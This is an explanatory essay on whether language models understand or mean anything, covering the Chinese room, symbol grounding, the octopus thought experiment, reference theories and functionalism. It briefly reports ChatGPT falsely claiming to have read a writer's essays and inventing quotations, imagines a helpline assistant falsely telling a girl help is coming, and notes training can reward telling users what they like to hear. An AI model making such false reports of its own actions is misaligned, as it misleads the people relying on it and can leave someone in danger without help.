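This overstates how freely we can interpret a program. You could invent a code that turned yesterday's conversation into a chess game, but it would probably produce illegal moves when someone asked a new question. The answers would still make sense as ordinary Chinese. That difference is a fact about the program, whatever interpretation anyone prefers. Searle could still say that it only shows which interpretation is most useful to outside observers. A running computer also has physical causal powers, and the program affects which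 ones it has. So the third premise isn't true by definition, and most of its support has to come from the story.

### Whether the whole system understands

The most common reply to the story is that the system as a whole understands Chinese, even though the man in the room doesn't. He is only one part of that system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols.

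Searle answers by supposing that he memorises the rule book and all the symbols, and does the calculations in his head while walking around outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that the system doesn't understand either, because it is just a part of him.

But part of a person can do things that the person can't. Jack Copeland, a critic discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that parts of our brains may solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, though most of us couldn't solve one if asked. David Cole and Ned Block argue that a man who memorised the program would be like someone with two personalities, one that speaks only English and one that speaks only Chinese.

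Cole supports this with an example in which the people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies won't give Searle's height or describe his breakfast. His memories and opinions don't influence them, so if they express anyone's understanding, it isn't his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this version the virtual mind reply. It holds that the running program may create a mind distinct from both the man and the room. In that case, whether the man understands Chinese is no more relevant than whether a single neuron understands English.

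Searle objects that the only reason to suppose there is a second mind in his head is that the program gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. He also worries that if input, output and a program in between are enough for understanding, his stomach might understand things too. This worry isn't very serious, since a stomach can't answer questions about a restaurant. But he is right that his critics haven't shown that anything in the room understands Chinese. They have shown that he can't rule it out by checking whether he understands Chinese himself.

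### Robots and simulated brains

Other critics accept that the room doesn't understand Chinese but think that a better machine would. One proposal is to put the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that it can see hamburgers and pick them up. Searle notes that these critics have conceded that symbol manipulation isn't enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this and just has more symbols to deal with.

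The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that even if a man shuffling symbols in a robot's head is the wrong sort of connection between its symbols and the world, other connections might be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if the robot destroyed much of Tokyo while Searle obliviously followed his instructions, he wouldn't be guilty, because he wouldn't be the one acting. So his failure to see what the robot "sees" does little to settle whether the robot understands. The symbol grounding problem is to explain which connections would give the robot's symbols meaning.

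Another proposal is to simulate the brain of a Chinese speaker, down to the firing of each neuron. Searle replaces the rule book with water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse, and the man opens and closes valves until Chinese answers come out. Searle says neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to produce understanding, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet.

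The comparison with rain works less well for things that computers do produce. A computer that simulates an accountant adding up your restaurant bill gives you a total you can pay. Searle would say that the computer doesn't know that "4" means 4, so the total is a real total only for the people who read it. He needs to show that understanding is more like rain than like a total.

Searle also has different grounds for his claim about the pipes than for his original claim. He could tell that he didn't understand Chinese, but he can't look into the pipes and find that nobody there does. He has to rely on the feeling that plumbing can't understand. About 300 years ago, the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz relied on a similar feeling. He asked his readers to imagine a thinking machine the size of a mill, and said that anyone who walked around inside would find only parts pushing one another and nothing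 to explain a perception. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, you could say the same of an enlarged brain. Searle believes that brains do understand, so he can't rely much on this feeling.

### Other minds and Block's lookup table

Some critics argue that we know other people understand Chinese only from their behaviour, so if a computer behaves the same way, we should say that it understands too. Searle replies that how we know someone understands is a different question from what understanding is. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that understanding is simply the right behaviour.

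Ned Block was among the first to make the systems reply, but he agrees with Searle that behaviour isn't enough. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagines a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour on any subject. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of that length in advance. Each time you type something, the machine searches for a stored conversation that begins the same way as yours and prints the next line. Its answers could be as good as a person's, but Block thinks it has no more intelligence than a toaster and that all the intelligence belongs to the programmers.

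The example is persuasive because the machine never works anything out. When it answers that the man left his hamburger uneaten, it is retrieving an answer that somebody wrote down years ago. So people who reject Searle's argument can still think that understanding depends on what happens inside a system. Churchland and Churchland say so explicitly, and they reject the Turing test as a sufficient test of intelligence.

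Nobody could build Block's machine. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10^100 conversations of a hundred words, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A language model that can chat sensibly about almost anything therefore cannot work by looking up whole conversations. It may still have memorised many phrases and common exchanges. If a helpline assistant has memorised a stock reply to "I hate my life", that reply is weak evidence of understanding, however kind it sounds.

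### The size of the program

Daniel Dennett thinks the Chinese room misleads people by making the program seem small. He calls such stories "intuition pumps", because they lead us to a conclusion by what they get us to picture. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he argues that a program able to hold a real conversation would need many layers of knowledge about the world and the other speaker, as well as ways of reflecting on its own answers. Readers of Searle's story picture a man matching a few squiggles with a few squoggles, and feel sure there is no understanding in the room without having pictured the program that is supposed to understand.

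For each token of its reply, a language model with 100 billion weights that uses all of them does roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions. A man who did one of these every second, day and night, would take over 6,000 years to produce one token. He could follow every step and still have no idea of the system as a whole.

Searle thinks scale and speed make no difference, since adding more meaningless steps doesn't add meaning. This might be right, but premises of this kind are often false. A glass of water is wet, for example, even though no single water molecule is. Searle accepts that a large enough system might have mental features that its parts lack, but he says this possibility "has nothing to do with computation". Dennett's objection shows that we shouldn't rely much on our sense of what the room lacks, though it doesn't show that a big program would understand anything. Searle's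 argument has little else to support its third premise.

### Whether the argument reaches neural networks

Schank's programmers wrote their scripts by hand, whereas a language model's weights come from training, so one might think that Searle's argument applies only to older kinds of AI.

Churchland and Churchland defend a version of this view. They describe a neural network as a device that turns one pattern of activity into another. They say it doesn't basically work by manipulating symbols according to rules, though it may learn to do so, as a person may learn logic. They conclude that the Chinese room argument doesn't work against such networks, even if it works against older programs.

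Searle responds with a "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers who do the work of the network's nodes and connections. None of them knows any Chinese, and he claims that the gym as a whole can't learn any either. Churchland and Churchland object that no neuron in their own brains understands English, though their whole brains do. They also calculate that a fair simulation of a human brain, with one person for each neuron and one for each connection, would need at least 10^14 people, or the populations of more than 10,000 earths. If someone assembled it, the Churchlands would expect it to think.

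Searle's better argument is that an ordinary computer can run any such network one step at a time. This is true of language models, whose nodes don't exist as separate physical parts. The chips that run them do arithmetic according to a program, and a man with enough paper could do the same arithmetic. It makes no difference to him whether a programmer chose the numbers or they came from training, so if Searle's argument works against Schank's programs, it works against language models too.

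The change does affect the argument's plausibility. Searle traced any apparent meaning in a computer to the people who program it and the people who use it. No programmer had the hamster message in mind when training set the weights, so at least some of what the assistant does with the message does not come from a programmer's understanding of it. The man in the room would also be multiplying long lists of numbers instead of matching shapes, and some of those numbers might track whether a writer is sad or what she has given away. He wouldn't notice, but researchers could look for such patterns. Searle would say that finding them only adds an outsider's interpretation, while his critics would say it is the sort of discovery Maxwell needed about light.

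### Biological naturalism

If programs don't produce understanding, something else in people must. Searle adds the premise that brains cause minds. It follows that anything else able to cause a mind must have causal powers at least equal to the relevant powers of brains. On his view, called biological naturalism, it can't get these powers just by running a program. He compares thinking to digestion and photosynthesis. Nobody expects a computer simulation of photosynthesis to produce sugar, and he thinks people expect a simulated mind to think only because they still half believe the mind is separate from the body.

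Searle repeatedly denied that only brains could think, though people often attribute that view to him. He said a machine could think, since we are such machines. In 1980, he allowed that Martians might think with brains made of different stuff, and ten years later he said that, for all we know, a thinking machine made of silicon chips or vacuum tubes might be possible. To produce a mind, an artificial brain would have to match what the brain does but wouldn't have to copy how it does it, just as an electric motor with enough power can move a car as fast as a petrol engine without burning anything.

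This makes his position more reasonable but less useful to someone who wants to know whether a given machine understands. Searle thinks it scientifically out of the question that the helpline assistant's silicon chips happen to produce consciousness as they produce heat. He says that running the program isn't enough by itself, but he doesn't say what someone would have to add.

### Life and having something at stake

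The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness probably depends on our nature as living organisms. You can copy a program from one computer to another because what it does is separate from the machine it runs on. Seth doubts that brains allow such a clean separation, because a neuron's signalling is bound up with the chemistry that keeps it alive. In his view, brains constantly predict and regulate the state of the body to keep it alive, and feelings such as hunger and fear originate in this process.

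Seth presents this as a case for taking life seriously and doesn't claim to have proved that a computer could never be conscious. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on AI's present course, but would become more plausible if machines became more like brains or living things. His argument is mainly about consciousness, so it supports a conclusion about understanding only if understanding requires consciousness.

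The enactive view connects life with meaning more directly. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced it in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), and Thompson developed it in *Mind in Life* (2007). One of its standard examples is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Sugar is a molecule like any other, but it is food for the bacterium, which has to keep rebuilding itself or die. On this view, things first have meaning because they can be good or bad for a living body. Ezequiel Di Paolo, another defender of the approach, adds that besides staying alive, the organism must be able to notice when things are getting worse and do something about it.

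By this standard, the helpline assistant lacks something very basic. Nothing in the girl's message can be good or bad for it, and it doesn't starve if its electricity is cut off. Giving it a battery and the goal of keeping the battery charged wouldn't satisfy most enactivists, because the machine still wouldn't have to produce and maintain its own body.

The bacterium has something at stake but can't understand a sentence, so having something at stake isn't sufficient for understanding language. It is also unclear why a stake should be necessary. An enactivist can say, much as Leo XIV might, that a counsellor understands danger and loss because she has lived a life in which she could be hurt. That is a plausible account of how people come to understand such things, but it doesn't show that this is the only way.

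### Which biological powers matter

Anyone who holds one of these views needs to specify which features of brains or bodies matter. Churchland and Churchland point out that brains also smell bad when they rot, and that nobody would require this of an artificial mind, just as nobody requires an aeroplane to lay eggs. They cite an artificial retina and an artificial cochlea that Carver Mead and his colleagues built from electronic circuits. These contained no neurochemicals, but their output was very similar to that of the organs they copied. The artificial retina can't be said to see anything, since it isn't connected to a brain, but it suggests that at least some of the brain's work doesn't depend on its chemistry.

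Searle gives thirst as an example of a mental state with a specific biological cause. Some kinds of thirst come from neurons firing in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, in response to a substance called angiotensin II. This is good evidence about what causes thirst in humans, but it doesn't show that a creature without angiotensin couldn't be thirsty. It is even weaker evidence about what is needed to understand why a girl might give away her hamster.

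In 1980, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn challenged Searle with a case in which surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that send the same signals in response to the same inputs. If the chips lack the right causal powers, Pylyshyn said, you would keep speaking exactly as you do now, but at some point you would stop meaning anything by it. Your friends wouldn't notice, and you would never say that anything had changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if nobody can tell creatures that really understand from creatures that only behave as if they do, natural selection couldn't have distinguished between them either.

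You can tell whether an artificial leaf really photosynthesises by checking whether it makes sugar. The obvious equivalent for understanding is to check for intelligent behaviour, but Searle says that a program could produce all of that without understanding anything. He says we credit dogs with mental states because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and because we can see that they are made of "similar stuff to ourselves". That works for dogs, but it would be a poor guide to Martians, who Searle thought might also have minds.

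Some property of living brains that scientists haven't yet identified may still be necessary for understanding. But until someone says what that property is and how to detect it, biological naturalism gives us a reason to be cautious about saying that a machine understands, and little reason to be confident that it doesn't.

### Whether understanding needs consciousness

Searle could answer that understanding produces the conscious experience of meaning something, as well as behaviour. In 2010, he wrote that the Chinese room shows that a program is not enough for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comments that the original argument doesn't directly support this shift to consciousness, since it was about understanding Chinese. Someone who doesn't link understanding to consciousness can hold that a program might understand without being conscious, or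 that a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding any language.

We seem to judge understanding without first settling questions about experience. If a toddler fetches her shoes when her father asks for them, he concludes she understood him. The encyclopedia also describes someone who hears the question "What's the sum of 5 and 7?" but has the conscious experience of hearing "What is the sum of 10 and 14?" He still answers "12", because the rest of his mind is working normally. It seems odd to say he misunderstood the question when everything he does with it is right. But it also seems odd to say he understood it perfectly, so the example is less decisive than it might look.

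In *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, Krzanowski (2025) argues that even a conscious language model might not mean anything by its words. He imagines a person copying Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The person is conscious and draws each sign on purpose, but the signs mean something only to people who can read them.

This is surely right, and the Chinese room already shows it. The man in the room is conscious the whole time but still doesn't understand Chinese. So Searle can't think that consciousness is sufficient for understanding, only that it is necessary, and the copier is no objection to that. The copier does count against the common assumption that if a chatbot turned out to have experiences, we would know it had meant what it said all along. Its experiences might have nothing to do with its words.

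Krzanowski thinks the copier lacks a commitment to something being true. In his view, a system that understands must be answerable to how things are and able, in principle, to recognise its own mistakes. He allows that a sufficiently complex organisation might produce this, but denies that current language models have it, mainly because their training optimises probabilities and not truth. That is a weak reason by itself, since a training objective doesn't fully describe what the trained system does. Studying how models handle their own errors would provide a better one. Suppose the assistant first treats the hamster message as small talk, and then the girl adds that she won't be needing her bike either. If the assistant then asks about the hamster, it has at least done what a person would do after recognising their own mistake.

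## Whether a system trained on text can mean anything by its words

Fodor's reply to the Chinese room left open which connections to the world would give a machine's symbols meaning. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave this question its usual name in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). According to *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024), he thought the room's conversation had meaning only because a Chinese speaker outside could read it. He asked how symbols could mean something to the system itself, instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

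Harnad compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that is entirely in Chinese. You look up a word and find characters you can't read, and looking those up leads only to more, until you arrive back at the word you started with. An adult who already speaks English might work out some of the words, since she can guess that Chinese has words for numbers and for eating, and look for patterns that fit. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes the harder version, in which Chinese would be your first language and you would have nothing to base your guesses on.

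Harnad answered that some symbols need a connection to something that isn't a symbol. He proposed two kinds of mental representation for this. One copies how things look, sound or feel, such as the shape of a horse. The other picks out features that stay the same from one horse to the next, so that you can tell horses from cows. Once you have attached "horse" and "stripes" to representations like these, you can learn from a definition that a zebra is a horse with stripes before you ever see one.

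*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) uses graph theory to work out which words must get their meaning from something other than definitions. It models a dictionary as a network in which the words in each definition link to the word they define. If the dictionary defines "big" as "large" and "large" as "big", you have to learn one of them some other way. The paper aims to find a "grounding kernel", a set of words from which you could learn all the others by reading definitions, and then the smallest such set. Humans would have to get the meaning of those first words from the senses and from handling things, or from something innate.

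Most words don't need their own connection to the world, but a model trained only on text seems to have no words with that connection to start from. Still, a dictionary is a poor comparison for its training data. A dictionary defines a hamster as a small rodent, but ordinary writing also includes accounts of people looking for a lost hamster and arguing about whose turn it is to clean the cage.

Harnad aimed his argument at programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he hoped that combining them with neural networks would solve the problem. But the vectors inside a neural network, which are long lists of numbers, don't obviously mean anything either. So in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Mollo and Millière ask what could connect those vectors to the world.

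### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They call the observable side of language, such as ink, pixels or sounds, its form. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are whatever a speaker wants to tell someone or get them to do:

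M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M contains every pair in which the expression can evoke the intent. Understanding an expression means getting from it to the intent. A listener starts from the expression's standing meaning, which stays the same across uses, and works out the intent from the situation and what she knows about the speaker. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns a real window, but text contains only the expression, not the window or the intent.

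In one thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are alone on separate islands. They chat through an underwater cable, using telegraphs left by earlier visitors. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and listens in. He knows no English and can't visit or see either island, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns. Over time, he learns to predict how B will answer A. He also notices that certain words turn up in similar places, and perhaps that he can often swap one for another. One day he feels lonely, so he cuts the cable and starts answering A as if he were B.

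At first this goes well, because A and B mostly chat to pass the evenings, and the replies only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one, and asks how it went. The octopus doesn't know what a rope or a coconut is, but B often wrote "Cool idea, great job!" when A talked about ropes and nails. The octopus sends that, and A may well be satisfied.

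Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs a couple of sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help her, because he doesn't know what any of her words stand for. Bender and Koller say he would have failed the Turing test here if A had lived long enough to notice the deception. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it a similar message.

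In their view, A made sense of the octopus's reply about the catapult entirely on her own. She assumed that someone who writes English has something to tell her, and worked out what B would have meant. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call a similar tendency "linguistic pareidolia", after the habit of seeing faces in clouds. Fluent, responsive text gives readers the impression of a mind behind it, even when the text is poor evidence of one.

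For a helpline, the catapult is more worrying than the bear. If the girl writes that she gave her hamster to her sister and the assistant replies "That's so kind of you!", the reply fits the message, so it may be that nobody notices anything has gone wrong.

### What the story assumes

Bender and Koller make the octopus extremely clever but give him very little to learn from. He has read only two people's messages, and presumably neither person ever explained how to fend off a bear. A language model's training data include hiking guides, hunters' memoirs and instructions for making spears. If you tell a current chatbot that a bear is coming at you and you have only sticks, it usually gives sensible advice, such as not running and making yourself look big.

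They could answer that the people who wrote the guides connected the words to real bears, and that the model only reuses their work. That may be true, but most people who know what to do about a bear are also reusing something they read. The argument therefore has to show that the octopus's words would lack meaning even if his advice were good.

The octopus also learns only by predicting text, and Bender and Koller use "language model" only for systems trained this way. Chatbots also go through posttraining, in which people judge their answers, and some process images. Strictly speaking, the argument doesn't cover them, though it raises the question of what posttraining adds.

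Bender and Koller acknowledge that the bear problem requires reasoning as well as a grasp of meaning, so they add a narrower case. Here they define the meaning of a computer program as the function that takes its inputs to its outputs. Suppose someone trains a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub but never shows it what any program does when it runs. In their view, the model couldn't learn what the programs mean.

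This is a cleaner case than the octopus, but real training data are rarely so clean. Shared code often comes with comments and with tests that give the right output for a certain input. In ordinary writing, too, people often explain what they meant, what they wanted and what happened next. Whether text contains enough information about people's intents is therefore partly an empirical question, and defining meaning as a relation to something outside text doesn't settle it.

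### Names that pass from speaker to speaker

People often refer to things they have never seen and know little about. Saul Kripke, whose puzzle about addition Ross borrowed, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam explained this by the chain of speakers who pass a word on. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name and pass it on, and two centuries later a schoolchild uses it for the same person. Kripke pointed out that many people's only belief about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic. They are wrong, because Richard Dedekind discovered the axioms first, but they are still talking about Peano.

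Millière and Buckner describe how Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) apply this theory to language models. The people who wrote the training text used "Peano" to talk about Peano. If a model counts as part of the community that uses the name, the model can use it to refer to him too. On this theory, the octopus's word "coconut" may refer to coconuts even though the octopus couldn't recognize one. Similarly, Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he could still ask whether there were any elms nearby.

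Reference of this kind takes very little understanding. If you overhear the word "bosun" and ask "What's a bosun?", your question is about bosuns, even though you don't know what they are.

Kripke thought that someone who picks up a name must "intend when he learns it to use it with the same reference" as the person he heard it from. This explains why a woman who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to her pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor when she calls her pet. But it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything.

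According to Millière and Buckner, Koch (2025) argues that a model's design can replace this intention. Developers build the model to continue the patterns in its training text, so it keeps using "Napoleon" as people used it, and Kripke required the intention only to secure this continuity. Koch limits this claim to proper names and words for natural kinds, such as "gold". Pepp (2025) drops the requirement. Citing cases of involuntary reference and the way children use language, she concludes that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on a name.

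Pepp's answer is simpler, but it makes reference very easy to achieve. If mechanical repetition is enough, a tape recorder playing back a lecture on Napoleon also produces words that refer to him. The recording is about Napoleon, so this isn't absurd. But nobody would say that the tape recorder has him in mind, so a model whose words refer in this way needn't have anything in mind either.

### Borrowed meaning and new names

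Lederman and Mahowald (2024) accept something like this comparison. Their view, "bibliotechnism", is that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries. A model's output gets its meaning from the human text in its training data, just as a library's copy of a book gets its meaning from what the author wrote. This is derived intentionality, like that of the road sign with the deer. Borg (2025) also thinks a model's sentences can have their standard meanings through deference to the people who speak the language, even if the model has no original intentionality.

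New names are a problem for bibliotechnism. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, discuss a task in which Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to rename a real historical figure and state some facts about the person. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is plausibly Robespierre. If nobody had called him that before, the model couldn't have borrowed the name's reference from earlier text. An obvious explanation is that the model intended to refer to Robespierre.

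Lederman and Mahowald respond that a model has beliefs and intentions if attributing them is the most tractable way to explain its behaviour. This solves the problem, but it makes the model much less like a library, since nobody needs to attribute intentions to a library. Pepp suggests that a model might instead have a more primitive ability to have a particular thing in mind, without full beliefs or intentions.

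Stone and Stojnić deny that anyone has to intend the new name to refer to Robespierre for it to do so. They imagine a friend who plays the same game and writes much the same text, but has muddled her history and was trying to describe Paul Barras, another politician of the time. They think her text is still about Robespierre. If so, the description determines who Marion Starlight is, whatever the friend had in mind. This is plausible, but the friend did at least intend to name someone. The example shows that a new name can refer to someone other than the person its user had in mind, but it is weaker evidence that something with no intentions could introduce a name.

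### Meaningful sentences that nobody means

Stone and Stojnić mainly ask whether a chatbot's sentences, such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain", have their ordinary meaning. They set aside whether the chatbot means anything by them.

Much of their evidence comes from human mistakes. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but accidentally says "rats". She has said something false, and she loses the point. Or suppose a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to her child but sends it to a nurse by accident. If the nurse tests a patient at four, he can fairly say he followed her instructions. In both cases, the words keep their ordinary English meaning even though the speaker had something else in mind.

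Stone and Stojnić think that marks count as a word because of the process that produced them. The process has to select an item from a stored vocabulary, and that item has to go back through a chain of users to the word's origin. Waves that happen to leave marks in the sand that look like "Spain" haven't written a word. "Racket", for instance, is two words, one for sports equipment and one for a loud noise. Training pushes a model's internal representation of "racket" in one direction when words like "serve" are nearby and in another when words like "din" are, so the model learns to handle them as separate items, as an English speaker does. Stone and Stojnić conclude that models generally produce real words, which bring their ordinary meanings with them.

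They also imagine a bot that retrieves relevant passages from a collection of texts and stitches them together with simple paraphrasing rules. They stipulate that the bot has no mind, but its sentences would still be English sentences and could be true or false. So a sentence can be meaningful even if whatever produced it understands nothing. A railway departure board is a more familiar example, although its designers decided in advance what its messages would mean, which nobody does for a chatbot's answers.

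This also explains how people can call a chatbot's answer false, which requires accepting that the answer meant something. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she doubted that it was reading them, it falsely answered "I am actually reading them—every word" and quoted lines she hadn't written.

The helpline assistant could make a more dangerous mistake of the same kind. Suppose it tells the girl "I've woken someone and she's coming to talk to you" without having sent the command that rings the phone. The girl might wait for help that isn't coming. Even if nothing in the system meant to deceive her, she would have understood the sentence correctly, and her mistake would be to believe it when it was false.

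### Meaning as a place in a network

On another theory, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Having the concept of an aunt, for example, largely means being ready to draw conclusions such as that an aunt is a woman and has a niece or nephew. Millière and Buckner report that Piantadosi and Hill (2022) use such a theory to defend language models. Piantadosi and Hill point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, though you can't point to justice and there are no perpetual motion machines. On their view, such words get their meaning from how they relate to other concepts. People's writing contains evidence of these relations, so a model could learn them from text.

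If this is right, a learner with only a Chinese dictionary could learn more than Harnad supposed, because the connections between words carry at least some of their meaning. But the theory works better for abstract words like "justice" than for words for physical things, like "hamster". Putnam imagined a planet just like ours, except that the clear liquid in its rivers isn't H₂O. Before they knew chemistry, people there would have connected "water" with rain, thirst and washing just as we do, but they would have been talking about a different liquid. So a word's place in a network doesn't by itself determine what it refers to.

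Ned Block, who developed a theory of this kind in 1986, questioned whether a concept's role is its content or only helps to determine it. Another difficulty is that if every meaning depends on the whole network, changing one belief might change every meaning. A counsellor who has just learned that hamsters are active at night would no longer mean quite the same thing by "hamster" as the girl does.

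The more serious objection for language models is that they may have learned which words go together without learning which claims support which. "Smoke" and "fire" often appear in the same paragraph, but someone who has these concepts also takes smoke as evidence of fire. Block's theory also required concepts to connect what a system perceives with what it does, and a model that only receives and produces text doesn't perceive or act in any straightforward sense. Piantadosi and Hill's argument makes it plausible that text contains the relations that matter, but it doesn't show that a given model has learned them.

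### Content from what a state is for

A frog's brain goes into a certain state when a fly passes, and sometimes when a bee does, and the frog shoots out its tongue. It seems natural to say that this state is about flies. But if the state is about whatever causes it, it must be about flies or bees, and the frog is never mistaken, even when it catches a bee.

Many philosophers try to solve this problem by asking what the state is for. According to Millière and Buckner, the main conditions in theories of this kind are that the state carries information about something and that the system uses that information. A history of selection then determines which information the state is supposed to carry. Frogs with this state did well because it helped them catch flies, so its function is to indicate flies, and it misfires when a bee triggers it. In a neural network, training can determine a state's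 function, as natural selection did for the frog.

Predicting the next token doesn't seem to be the right kind of training. An internal state that tracks whether the subject of a sentence is plural helps the model predict the verb, so its function concerns text. A state that tracks the capital of Spain helps only because people usually write the truth about it. If the training data repeatedly gave the capital as Seville, the model would learn to predict Seville.

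Mollo and Millière argue that posttraining can give a model internal states that are about the world. When people rate a model's answers and prefer accurate ones, training selects internal states because they help the model get the facts right. These states then have the function of carrying information about the world, which reaches them through text written by people who live in it. Millière and Buckner conclude that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to have such states. A text-only model could have states about Madrid if training selected them for accuracy about Madrid, while a model with a camera might have no states about the world if training only ever rewarded it for predicting the next patch of an image.

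This argument is weak because it relies on human raters, who can only reward answers that seem accurate to them. Stone and Stojnić note that raters often prefer an answer that convincingly supports a mistaken user to one that disappoints him. Training might then select states for tracking what people like to hear. This is the problem of the fly and the bee again, because selection can't distinguish the truth from what raters take to be the truth. Checking answers against something other than the raters' opinions would help, for example by searching Guinzburg's essay for the lines that ChatGPT claimed to quote.

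On this theory, it therefore matters how a helpline's developers score its assistant. Asking teenagers how caring each reply sounded will select for states that track what sounds caring. The developers are more likely to get states that track danger if they use records of which writers turned out to be in danger.

One could still object that any aboutness the assistant gets in this way is borrowed from the developers, since they chose what to reward. But it would differ from the aboutness of the soft-drink machine, whose state changed meaning when its owners moved it to Panama. On Mollo and Millière's account, the function of a model's state depends on how training shaped it and doesn't change when someone new reads the output. Whether this is enough for original intentionality depends on whether selection by people can produce it, as natural selection is supposed to have done in us.

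### What each theory implies for a language model

These theories give different answers partly because some are about sentences, while others are about what a word refers to or what goes on inside the model.

| Where meaning comes from | Are the model's sentences meaningful? | Do its words refer to things? | Does it have original intentionality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicative intents | Not if it learned only from text; readers supply the meaning | Not if it learned only from text | Not if it learned only from text |
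| Chains of use | Yes | Yes, if the chain reaches the model | The theory doesn't require it |
| Borrowing from human text | Yes | Yes, though new names may need intentions | Not for borrowed words |
| Conventions of the language | Yes | Yes | The theory doesn't require it |
| Place in a network of concepts | Yes, if it has learned the right relations | Reference matters less | Possibly |
| Selected function | The theory is mainly about internal states | Its states can be about things, if training selected for accuracy | Yes, unless selection by people only lends it |

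In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) argues that reference is more complicated than a yes or no answer suggests. Rhee, a physicist, objects to the picture of words hooking onto things, because nobody can look for the hooks in other people's heads. We judge that a woman is talking about Paris because she can tell Paris, France from Paris, Texas, accepts corrections, and keeps to the subject. On this account, reference consists of a "profile" of descriptions, memories, perceptions, feelings, inferences and ways of using a word. People's use of words leaves patterns in text, and training turns those patterns into numbers, so a language model can get some of this profile second-hand, but not the perceptions or memories.

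If Rhee is right, it is natural to think of reference as a matter of degree. The helpline assistant could have much of the profile for "hamster", including that children get attached to hamsters and rarely give them away, but no memory of holding one. This is a proposal about how to describe reference, not evidence that any particular model has a rich profile for anything. But it suggests that the helpline could more usefully ask how much of the profile the assistant would need in order to see why the girl's message is worrying.

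## The view that the right behaviour or organisation is enough

To find out how much of that profile its assistant has, the helpline could watch how it handles messages about hamsters, and researchers could examine the network's inner workings. Functionalists and their allies think this would leave nothing more to find out.

Most versions of this view owe something to Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in another room and has to work out which is which. Turing chose typed messages so that the machine's looks and voice wouldn't count against it. He predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes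 of questioning.

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that, by this standard, you could be sure that a machine thinks only by being the machine. The same is true of other people, but instead of arguing about whether they think, we follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

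Turing then imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet. The examiner suggests changing "a summer's day" to "a spring day", and the machine answers that this wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody would like the comparison. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep answering like this. Current chatbots can do so, though their training data almost certainly include Turing's paper.

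*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) quotes Stevan Harnad's version of the argument. If you had written to a pen-pal all your life, you wouldn't need to see her to conclude that she had a mind. Harnad thought it would therefore be arbitrary to deny that a machine pen-pal had one "just because it was a machine". This argument works against someone who has no other reason to deny it. But you would have assumed that your pen-pal had grown up somewhere and learned to write as you did. If you found out that she was a program trained on billions of other people's letters, you would learn something relevant about why her letters sound as they do.

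### Functionalism

Turing's game tests only behaviour. Functionalists also care about what happens between the question and the answer, and they think a mental state is whatever does a certain job in a system. Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, illustrates this with a tiny theory on which bodily damage causes pain, pain causes anxiety, and anxiety causes nail-biting. Following a method of the philosopher David Lewis, you replace the mental words with letters:

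There is an x and a y such that bodily damage causes x, x causes y, and y causes nail-biting.

Pain is then whatever x turns out to be, and anxiety is whatever y turns out to be. A serious theory would need far more claims, including some about how pain affects what you want and say. But none would have to mention neurons, so a creature without neurons could be in pain if one of its states had the right causes and effects.

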